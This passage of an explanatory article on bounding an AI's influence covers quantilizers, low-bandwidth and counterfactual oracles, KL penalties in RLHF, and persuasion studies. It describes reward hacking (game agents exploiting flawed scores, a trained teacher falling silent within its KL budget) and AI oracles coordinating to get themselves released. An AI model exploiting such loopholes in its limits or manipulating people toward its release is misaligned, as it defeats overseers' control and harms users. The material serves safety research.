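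This is a good argument for capping the largest ratio, as epsilon does, instead of the average. Carey adds that many published methods add imitation and score-seeking into one total, and that a system that picks the action with the highest total has no such cap. If the baseline would choose that action one time in a billion, the system has made it a billion times as likely.

### What the guarantee assumes

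The proof fails if the effects that the score leaves out can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the baseline adviser's answers leave people £1,000 better off in some way that the score ignores, and the other half leave them £1,000 worse off. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey shows that if an action's hidden benefit can be as large as c, the guarantee weakens by c × (1 − q)/q, which is nine times c at q = 0.1. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the baseline exactly has any guarantee. This matters for an adviser because advice often has benefits that nobody scores, such as reassurance.

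Carey also tried quantilizers on three computer games, giving the AI a misleading score in each. In the first, a car has to get out of a valley, but the score rewards being far to the right. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finishing line. In the second, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but it earned points for leaning and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers, which learned only from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on the real objective in all three games.

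Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better than imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. Only pinball met the conditions of Taylor's proof, so her theory did not predict where the method would help.

### Finding a baseline

According to Taylor and colleagues (2016), the main difficulty is getting a baseline. A random action from the baseline must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to complete the task. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If a human expert would solve a problem one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and its expected harm could then be a million times the expert's.

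A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate for the base distribution D. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking the model to answer as a good person would, drawing N = 1/q answers and returning the best one. This only approximates a quantilizer, but the same cap holds, because an answer that the model gives with probability D(a) has at most an N × D(a) chance of appearing in N draws.

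Each halving of q doubles the number of answers the model must write, so the compute needed grows quickly. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers means writing all 1,000. The post also gives reasons to doubt that the baseline would be safe. The model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking it to write as an extremely capable person improves the answers but also raises the chance that it imitates, say, a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. With a very small q, the chosen answer might even be what a deceptive AI posing as a human would write. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its language model only by becoming more dangerous. One reply was that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that maximise a score, and that nobody expected them to be safer than the model they sample from.

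Training one model to give the selected answers directly would take less compute. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### From one answer to ten

In a quantilizer, ln(1/q) corresponds to epsilon. It is the largest value, over all answers, of ln(AI's probability / baseline's probability), measured in *nats* (a bit, the base-2 unit, is about 0.69 nats). At q = 0.9, the limit is 0.105 nats, about the same as for the insurer's noisy count.

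If the AI quantilizes each answer separately, the ratios multiply, as they do in basic composition. The table shows how much more likely the AI can make a particular answer, or series of ten answers, than the baseline would. The last column shows the resulting answer quality, assuming that the quality of the baseline's answers follows a bell curve and that the score measures it correctly.

| q | ln(1/q) | Largest factor, one answer | Largest factor, ten answers | Average gain in quality per answer |
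|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 0.20 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 10 billion | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 10²⁰ | 2.67 |

In the earlier example, an assistant persuades someone that their business partner is dishonest. If a trusted adviser answering questions about the business would cast doubt on the partner in one answer out of ten, the adviser would do so ten times in a row only once in ten billion conversations. An AI with q = 0.1 and a score that happens to favour such remarks would do it in every conversation, even though the trusted adviser might well have given each of the answers.

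Repetition is much less dangerous if the harm of each answer doesn't depend on the others. The expected harm in each round is then at most 1/q times the baseline's, so the same bound holds for the total. A long series of film recommendations from a quantilizer poses little danger, because one bad film doesn't make the next one worse. The factor of ten billion matters when harm comes from the combination of answers, as when someone slowly loses trust in a partner. MIRI's summary reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

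### Why the square-root saving disappears

Advanced composition relies on privacy losses that partly cancel, but a quantilizer's losses don't cancel. Leaving aside an answer at the cut-off, every answer it gives has probability D(a)/q, so the log-ratio is always ln(1/q) and the average loss equals the largest possible loss.

The insurer's losses had to cancel because e^(−Z), where Z is the loss, averages 1. That holds only if every output possible under one distribution is also possible under the other. The quantilizer in the savings example fails this condition because it never recommends paying off the mortgage, which the baseline adviser recommends 30% of the time. For a quantilizer, e^(−Z) is always q, so its average falls short of 1 by 1 − q, which is the baseline's probability of giving an answer that the quantilizer never gives.

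With q = 0.9, the loss over 100 answers is 100 × 0.105, or 10.5 nats, so a series of answers can become up to about 38,000 times as likely. A mechanism with the same limit of 0.105 in both directions would have a total loss of about 6.1 nats at δ = 10⁻⁶. Accepting that small chance of failure lowers the quantilizer's total by only about a millionth of a nat.

Drawing N answers and keeping the best has a lower average loss, ln N − 1 + 1/N, because sometimes all N draws are poor and the best of them is not very good. For ten draws, the average loss is 1.4 nats instead of 2.3. The average total still grows in proportion to the number of answers given, so it reaches about 140 nats after a hundred answers, each the best of ten draws.

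For a single answer, it does no damage that the limit only stops answers from becoming much more likely. An adviser who leaves out an important warning has given a different answer, and that answer's probability can't rise by more than a factor of 1/q either. Yan and Van Roy's limit on manipulated recommendations was also one-sided, but it stopped a series of ratings from becoming much less likely.

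### Limiting whole conversations

One solution is to quantilize the whole conversation at once. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, developed a general version of this for *policies*, which are complete plans for responding to whatever happens. Kosoy's method compares how common each situation is over time under the AI's policy and under the baseline policy. It finds the largest factor by which the AI's policy makes any situation more common, and subtracts a penalty proportional to that factor from the AI's score. A computer can find the policy with the best resulting score in a reasonable time if the possible situations are few enough to list. The method covers a harm only if the harm is part of a situation, such as the user believing that the partner is dishonest, so the list has to include what the user believes.

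Quantilizing whole conversations recovers the lost saving in the bell-curve example. Suppose a conversation has 100 answers whose qualities are independent and add up to its score. In a conversation drawn from the best tenth, the answers are on average 0.18 standard deviations better than the baseline's, and the total loss is 2.3 nats. Quantilizing each answer separately at q = 0.9 gains 0.20 standard deviations per answer, but the total loss is 10.5 nats. Quantilizing the whole conversation has a lower total loss because it allows an occasional poor answer, which makes some individual losses negative.

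However, the gain per answer shrinks with the square root of the length. Over 10,000 answers, the same 2.3 nats would make each one only 0.018 standard deviations better, which nobody would notice. The AI would also have to know the length in advance and predict everything the user will say.

Kosoy's other solution, described in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, keeps the steps short but changes the AI's goal. The user works on a task and regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail, and how soon, if she carries on without help. The AI can take over for a short time, but only by quantilizing what she would have done herself. It is scored on the odds she reports at the end of that time, and then it starts again with her new report.

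The AI might raise her reported odds by misleading her. Suppose she rates her chance of success at 99% and is right. Without the AI's help, she then has at most a 1% chance of doing something that would corrupt her judgement and ruin the task. If the AI samples five things she might do next and picks the one after which she would report the best odds, the chance of picking a corrupting action is at most 5%. At least 95% of the time, the AI finds the best of several real options, which may be worth the extra risk.

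The steps need to be short because the AI is most useful for hard tasks. Someone who expects to fail eventually might give herself a 5% chance of success, and most of the successes she reports might then be mistakes. But she probably doesn't expect to fail in the next hour. If her risk of being misled is 0.1% per step when she works alone, it is at most 0.5% with five samples. Over 100 steps, that could add up to 39%, compared with about 10% working alone. This is nowhere near a 5¹⁰⁰-fold increase, because the AI isn't choosing small changes at each step to serve a later purpose.

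Critics at first objected that a series of quantilized steps could behave like an unaligned AI that picks human-like actions whenever they serve its own purposes. One of them, in the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, accepted that the scheme avoids this because the user does the evaluating. But the scheme still needs users whose reported odds are accurate, which would rule out the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment, who without feedback followed the unreliable chatbot more often than the reliable one. Another objection was that computers are so much better than people at chess that people misjudge many of the best moves. Kosoy replied that an AI limited in this way would still play much better than its user, although not as well as an unrestricted one.

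The scheme also assumes the AI is trying to improve the user's next report. An adviser with its own aim that lasts across steps could still use the ten-billion-fold factor.

### Short lists of allowed answers

In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that can only answer questions, but it can still affect the world by what it tells people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle free to choose any answer would always get itself released.

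Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list that its designers have checked for dangerous answers. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". The designers might also estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. The oracle's reward depends only on its current answer, not on anything that happens afterwards. Without this rule, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together persuade someone to let it out.

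For example, the list might contain 32 companies, and the oracle's reward might depend on how well its chosen company's shares do over the next week. If the chosen company ranks r-th, the reward is (32 − r)/31, which is 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. Choosing one of 32 companies conveys five bits.

The oracle might make its own answer come true, since investors may buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had stayed silent. For other questions, they designed a second system, the *counterfactual oracle*. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees its answer, and an automatic system later checks the answer against events. The oracle earns a reward only for these unseen answers, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader and its answers can be any length.

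They illustrated the difference with invented companies. Each company's profit is 70% of what it would have made if nobody had read a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicts. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company makes 7.8. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, which is right only if nobody reads it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have to answer 10.5, the only forecast that comes true.

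### Two safe halves of a dangerous message

Length limits have their own composition problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

Suppose designers ask two oracles which of 1,024 contractors should maintain the oracles' computers, and contractor 613 would set the oracles free. The first oracle names a group of 32 contractors and the second names a position within the group. The designers have checked the 32 possible messages from each oracle, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. If the designers can find out whether the first oracle chose the right group before they ask the second, they can reward the first and shut it down, which avoids the problem. But if they can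 judge only the final choice, the oracles do best by naming the group and position of contractor 613. They can do this without communicating, because each can work out what the other will do.

The bits add in full, 5 plus 5, just as a quantilizer's losses do. A single oracle that cared about its reward over several questions could do the same thing. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions divide into small parts, each of which people can check before going on to the next.

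### A bit limit is nearly a selection limit

Quantilizers and short answers restrict an AI to a similar degree. A quantilizer with fraction q performs about as well as a system that picks the best answer it can express in log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits.

Suppose first that a computer prints a numbered list of answers, drawn at random from the baseline, and the AI may only reply with a number. A list of 8,192 answers has a 99.97% chance of including at least one from the best 1/1,024 of the baseline, and the AI needs 13 bits to point to it. A 13-bit optimiser therefore does at least as well as the quantilizer, except when the list includes none of these answers.

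There are 1,024 possible 10-bit messages. If the baseline gives each an equal chance, the best one makes up the top 1/1,024 of the baseline, so a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 must choose it or one equally good.

This argument assumes that the baseline gives short messages a reasonable share of its probability, and that the people receiving the number look up the answer and act on it. It also assumes that a fixed procedure generates the list, because an AI that wrote the list itself could put anything on it. The match is only approximate, since the three extra bits in the first half of the argument raise the largest possible factor on harm from 1,024 to 8,192.

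Some people have criticized quantilizers for being nearly equivalent to low-bandwidth oracles, arguing that researchers had already looked at restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory. But a quantilizer can write a full page while being only as selective as a 10-bit message, which a low-bandwidth oracle can't do.

### Why length is a poor measure for prose

Counting bits makes sense for yes-or-no answers and short lists, and the limits on max-information used it to cap how far a short output could mislead an analyst. It is close to useless for ordinary advice. English carries something like one bit per letter even after allowing for how predictable it is, so a page of 3,000 letters carries about 3,000 bits. A length limit would treat a page repeating standard medical guidance the same as an equally long page arguing the reader out of treatment. A limit strict enough to rule out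 the second page would rule out nearly all useful writing.

A short answer can also have an enormous effect. Suppose a general asks an oracle whether the other side is about to attack and will strike first if the answer is yes. The oracle's one-bit answer then determines whether there is a war.

Comparing the AI with a baseline adviser handles this case better. If a trusted adviser would answer yes only one time in 1,000, an AI that always answers yes has made that answer a thousand times more likely, which uses about 10 bits even though the answer is one bit long. The near-equivalence fails here because the designers wrote the list of allowed answers instead of drawing it from the baseline. If they had drawn two answers at random from the trusted adviser, both would have been no 99.8% of the time.

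This protection depends on the trusted adviser being nearly sure. If the evidence were evenly balanced and the trusted adviser would answer yes half the time, an AI that always answered yes would use 0.69 nats, less than a third of what an AI with q = 0.1 uses to choose a recipe.

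## Limits on an AI's average deviation from a baseline

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single answer can become. Developers of language models have more often limited an average, the KL divergence between a model's answers and a baseline's. If the AI gives answer y with probability P(y) and the baseline adviser gives it with probability Q(y), the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

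An AI's average deviation from a baseline is the log-ratio that epsilon caps, averaged over the answers the AI gives. It is zero for an AI that copies the baseline exactly.

### The limit in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that pursues its scores alone will learn to exploit them. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers therefore usually train for

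average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where the reference is often the model as it stood before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant fixes a maximum KL and looks for the highest reward within it, which is a budget in the plain sense.

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's baseline probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral reply at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With β = 1, training raises the neutral reply's share only to 23%, at a KL of about 0.07 nats. If the developers exaggerate the values to 3 and 0, the share reaches 69%, at about 1 nat. A tight limit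 on deviation therefore preserves the baseline's faults as well as its strengths.

Some developers now train without the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, drops it as unnecessary because the model can move a long way from its starting point while learning to reason at length. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several other projects that got better results without the penalty. According to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty also becomes unnecessary if the reward model gives cautious scores to unfamiliar answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL limit a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. A deployed assistant may therefore have no KL budget, even if its predecessors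 did.

### Adding up over a conversation

KL is convenient for accounting because it obeys the *chain rule*: the KL of a whole conversation is exactly the sum of the KLs of the AI's answers, averaged over the conversations the AI actually has. This holds because the log-ratio for a conversation, like a privacy loss, is the sum of the log-ratios for its steps, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The user's own messages cancel, because a user who has seen the same text replies in the same way whether the AI or the baseline wrote it.

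The insurer's 100 noisy counts, at 0.005 nats each, have a total KL of about 0.5 nats. This sum has no δ or square-root term, and it holds even when each question depends on the last answer. An adviser that gives 10,000 answers a year could stay within a total of 1 nat by keeping each answer's KL to 0.0001 nats or less.

A KL limit on an AI's text also applies to whatever the reader does with it, as epsilon does under the post-processing rule. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a reader who sees text y takes action a with probability g(a | y). The joint probability of text and action is P(y) × g(a | y) with the AI and Q(y) × g(a | y) with the baseline. The factor g cancels from the ratio, so the KL for text and action together equals the KL for the text. Keeping only the action can't increase the KL. For example, an AI that wrote "couch" wherever the baseline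 wrote "sofa" would have a large KL for its text and none for readers' decisions.

The limit on text therefore also limits decisions. Suppose someone would be equally likely to accept or refuse an offer after talking to the baseline adviser. With a total KL of 0.01 nats, the AI can raise the chance of acceptance to at most 57%. With 0.1 nats it can raise it to 72%, and with 0.69 nats it can make acceptance certain. The proof assumes that the reader reacts only to the words, so KL does not measure any added influence from people believing the same sentence more readily when an AI writes it.

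### Rare events are cheap

As with privacy loss, a low average can hide large changes in unlikely events. Suppose the baseline adviser would give some disastrous piece of advice one time in a million. The AI gives it with probability p and otherwise behaves like the baseline. Its KL is almost exactly

p × ln(p/0.000001) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

| Probability raised from one in a million to | KL (nats) | Log-ratio on the disastrous advice |
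|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 13.1 |

Raising the probability of the disastrous advice from one in a million to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, about the same as for 16 of the insurer's noisy counts. Moving an even choice from 50% to 70% also gives a divergence of 0.08 nats. If the disastrous advice would lose the user £1 million, its expected cost has risen from £1 to £10,000, and a KL limit counts this the same as a mild push on an ordinary decision.

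Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the problem can be much worse when the errors in a reward model are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance that a baseline answer scores above t falls as 1/t². An AI could write answers that score a million one time in 10,000, which adds 100 to its average reward. The baseline would do this one time in a trillion, so the KL is about 0.002 nats. If the AI instead writes answers that score a billion one time in ten million, the average gain is still 100 but the KL is only about 0.000002 nats. The AI can therefore raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL, while being no more useful than the baseline.

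If the chance falls as e^(−t) instead, scoring a million one time in 10,000 takes about 100 nats of deviation, and the trick fails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and their scores looked light-tailed in this way. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would overrate. The best string they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of deviation and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

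### When the baseline is a prediction of a person

So far the baseline has been the trusted adviser. But nobody knows a person's exact probabilities, so developers use a model trained to predict what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that a KL limit relative to such a model can fail even if the person is completely trustworthy.

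Training makes the predictor unlikely to give a low probability to what the person does, but it does much less to rule out things the person never does. Suppose the person would never recommend a certain fraud, and the predictor gives the recommendation a probability of one in a thousand. The predictor is very accurate by the usual measure, since the KL from the person to the predictor is 0.001 nats. If an AI recommends the fraud 10% of the time, the KL from the AI to the predictor is only 0.37 nats, but the KL from the AI to the person is infinite.

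Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about the person, with more weight for shorter descriptions. Each hypothesis has an altered version in which the person behaves the same way until some new event, such as the first message in Icelandic, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both versions have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't distinguish them. The altered version gets less weight only because its description is longer. If the extra part takes 20 bits to write down, the altered versions together keep at least about a millionth of the total weight.

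An AI can wait for the event and follow the twin's policy from then on. Its total deviation from the baseline is at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. More data about the person doesn't help much, because there will always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

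### The silent teacher

Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so the team looked for the same behaviour in a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the team trained an agent based on another copy to play the teacher. The agent was rewarded according to how positively an automatic sentiment scorer rated the student's replies. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (word fragments). The agent's design capped its total KL from the original Mixtral over the whole conversation at a budget of either 10 or 20 nats. The results come from three training runs at each budget. The team discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because the agent had learned too little.

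With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent student earned a neutral score of 0.5, which was better than risking a negative reply. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. In both cases, it used most of its budget in the first few turns. After several silent turns, the original Mixtral also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget.

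The paper calls it doubtful that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e^10 is about 22,000) would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. So the agent was probably much further from real people than from the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. This doesn't confirm the theorem, since the agent was too weak to wait for a new event and exploit it, but it shows reward training amplifying a simple behaviour to which the baseline gave a low probability.

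When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the share of silent turns did not fall, and with a budget of 20 nats it rose. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count KL over the whole conversation rather than per token. Likewise, an adviser that persuaded someone their business partner was dishonest would use KL only once, because its later answers could match the baseline's.

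### Asking for help

The team proposes keeping the KL limit but changing the baseline to a *pessimistic* imitator. This imitator keeps every hypothesis about the person that still has a reasonable share of the weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses put the chance of recommending the fraud at 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help.

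As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis about the person, it never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any AI within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same KL divergence of the person. The imitator also asks for help less and less often over time. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

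In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan fails once you want the AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. People can reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if the steps include things they would never have tried. Another commenter suggested applying the limit to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens, much as defenses for image classifiers work at several scales. In theory this adds nothing if the limit is measured against the true person, because summarizing is post-processing. It might help if the limit is measured against an imperfect predictor of that person.

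Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL limit. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose by its own estimate from trying an untested scheme. When its own forecast falls below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor, and mentors also take over at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that it never triggers a new event with a short enough description before a mentor has done so. Like the earlier theorem, these results apply to an ideal agent that nobody can run.

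### Other measures of deviation

Several groups have replaced KL with a measure that gives more weight to large ratios. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1. It is about 100 for the advice whose probability went from one in a million to 1%, and 0.16 for the choice that went from 50% to 70%. *Correlated Proxies* applies the limit to the situations the AI brings about as well as to its actions. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management, and in training a language model, these wider limits gave better results on the true objective than limits on actions alone.

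Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that runs from the average loss (KL divergence) to the maximum. They prove that at any order above 1, a fixed budget limits how much reward the AI can gain from a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. In their experiments, higher orders reduced extreme scores and kept the learned reward closer than KL did to a more reliable reward.

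Even a better measure doesn't distinguish good deviations from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested KL and chi-squared limits in four small simulated worlds, each with a loophole in the reward, to see whether any penalty strength would rank the intended behaviour above both the loophole and the original safe behaviour. With one of the rules for turning the agents' learned estimates into actions, no strength did so in any of the ten runs in three of the worlds, under either measure. In the fourth world, at least one strength did in each of the ten runs.

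### A vendor's limit on recommendations

Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, considers deviation budgets from the customer's side. A company that uses a commercial AI for decisions can change the prompts but not the vendor's training. Park models the vendor's control as a budget κ, which limits how far the AI's recommendations can deviate from their usual pattern to at most κ nats of KL divergence.

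Suppose the AI must choose between two options and normally recommends B with probability p. To reverse the recommendation, the company has to get that probability below 50%, which needs a κ of at least

½ × ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).

This is 0.51 nats when p is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999.

Park wrote 20 business scenarios about safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the contamination (A) or stop and find the source (B). In every scenario, option B matches the values that vendors say they train for. Each model answered every scenario 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' interests, looming bankruptcy and competition. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku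 4.5, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant.

| Model | Scenarios where it normally favours B | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama, after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases involving the welfare of third parties and Claude in 11%, so a company's choice of vendor partly determines which trade-offs it can still make. The trained Llama reversed less often in scenarios with higher thresholds. At least one pressure caused a reversal in half of the scenarios with a threshold below 0.3 nats and in none above 1 nat.

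In a second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Shareholders came first 69% of the time before training and 28% afterwards, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. The overall ranking stayed about as lopsided, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another.

The evidence for κ itself is indirect. A KL limit in training restricts how much two models' answers to the same prompt can differ, whereas Park compares one model's answers to different prompts. The experiment therefore can't show that a KL limit caused the rigidity, and Park presents κ as an effective limit inferred from behaviour.

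### Safety and flexibility share a budget

Park's most useful point for an influence budget is that a vendor that lowers κ to prevent harmful recommendations also prevents some that a customer has good reason to want. Park's example is a hospital or other organisation that must by law allocate scarce treatment by clinical criteria, but finds that the vendor's training against discrimination stops the AI from endorsing those criteria. If endorsing them requires an average deviation greater than κ, no prompt will help. The organisation has to accept the vendor's position, change vendors or take the AI out of the decision.

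How severe the conflict is depends on the measure. Suppose the vendor sets the budget just high enough to let a 90% recommendation fall to 50%. The same budget would also let an AI raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster:

| What the vendor limits | Budget needed for the reversal (nats) | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio (KL) | 0.51 | 5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1.02 | 0.13% |
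| Largest log-ratio | 1.61 | 0.0005% |

An average limit therefore protects poorly against the disaster, because a vendor that allows ordinary changes in the AI's recommendations must also allow a 50,000-fold increase in the disaster's probability. A cap on the largest ratio allows the same changes while limiting that increase to fivefold. The cap has to be looser for firmer recommendations, and one that lets the AI reverse a recommendation it makes 99% of the time would permit a fiftyfold increase.

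Like epsilon, these limits don't distinguish good reversals from bad ones. Keeping the food plant running because the contamination test was faulty would use as much of the budget as keeping it running to save money, unless the baseline adviser would treat the two requests differently.

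## Measured persuasion: does influence on people add up?

Quantilizers, short lists of answers and KL penalties all limit what an AI writes, but setting an influence budget also requires a rough estimate of how those words affect readers. If one answer shifts a person's view slightly, a hundred answers might shift it a hundred times as far, as epsilons add in basic composition. The total might grow more slowly, because later answers repeat earlier ones or because people forget. It might also grow faster, as in Oberman's model, where flattery makes people more likely to follow the next piece of advice. Researchers have measured the persuasive effect of many single conversations but of very few long series.

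### What one conversation does

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then had them chat by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders moved agreement 13.9 points further than the control chats did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 9.7 for elite debaters who had trained against the AI.

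Views on candidates seem harder to move. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment in which US voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Trump or Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the Harris bot moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters who talked to the Trump bot moved a little over two points towards Trump. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

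Within a conversation, extra argument has diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that had to write short messages at a human pace. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller, or about 9.7 points. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of claims, 37 claims would have moved people 30 points. Under a square-root rule they would have moved people 17 points. The real figure was 13.9, and across all the human and AI conditions the effect tracked the logarithm of the number of claims. (The two versions of the AI also differed in speed and length, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.)

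*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling the AI to be brief halved its word count and cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, with no detectable loss of effect.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated exposure by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

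| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. The covert effect could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.12, which is a third of the open effect. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow that range.

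Velez and colleagues attribute the gap to what people choose to talk about. Survey experiments put people into an openly persuasive conversation, but a chatbot can't force its users into one. They conclude that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies had not carried over to the real world.

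Secrecy probably explains little of the gap. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change the effect. The amount of argument is a more likely cause, since a subject that comes up in passing gets only a few sentences, while open persuasion takes up the whole conversation.

One point can still matter across a large population. Among ten million users, it would be 100,000 people.

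### What a proportional rule would have predicted

We can compare these results with epsilon by converting them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Epsilon limits changes in odds, so log-odds are in the same units, nats. Suppose someone starts at 50%, where the log-odds are zero. A rise of 21 points takes them to 71%, which is ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90 nats. A rise of one point takes them to 51%, which is ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04 nats.

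Now suppose the policy came up once a week and each covert exchange had the same effect as the open conversation. A proportional rule would add 0.90 nats each time:

| Exchanges | Total (nats) | Predicted share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 8 | 7.2 | 99.9% |

The measured share after eight weeks was equivalent to 51%.

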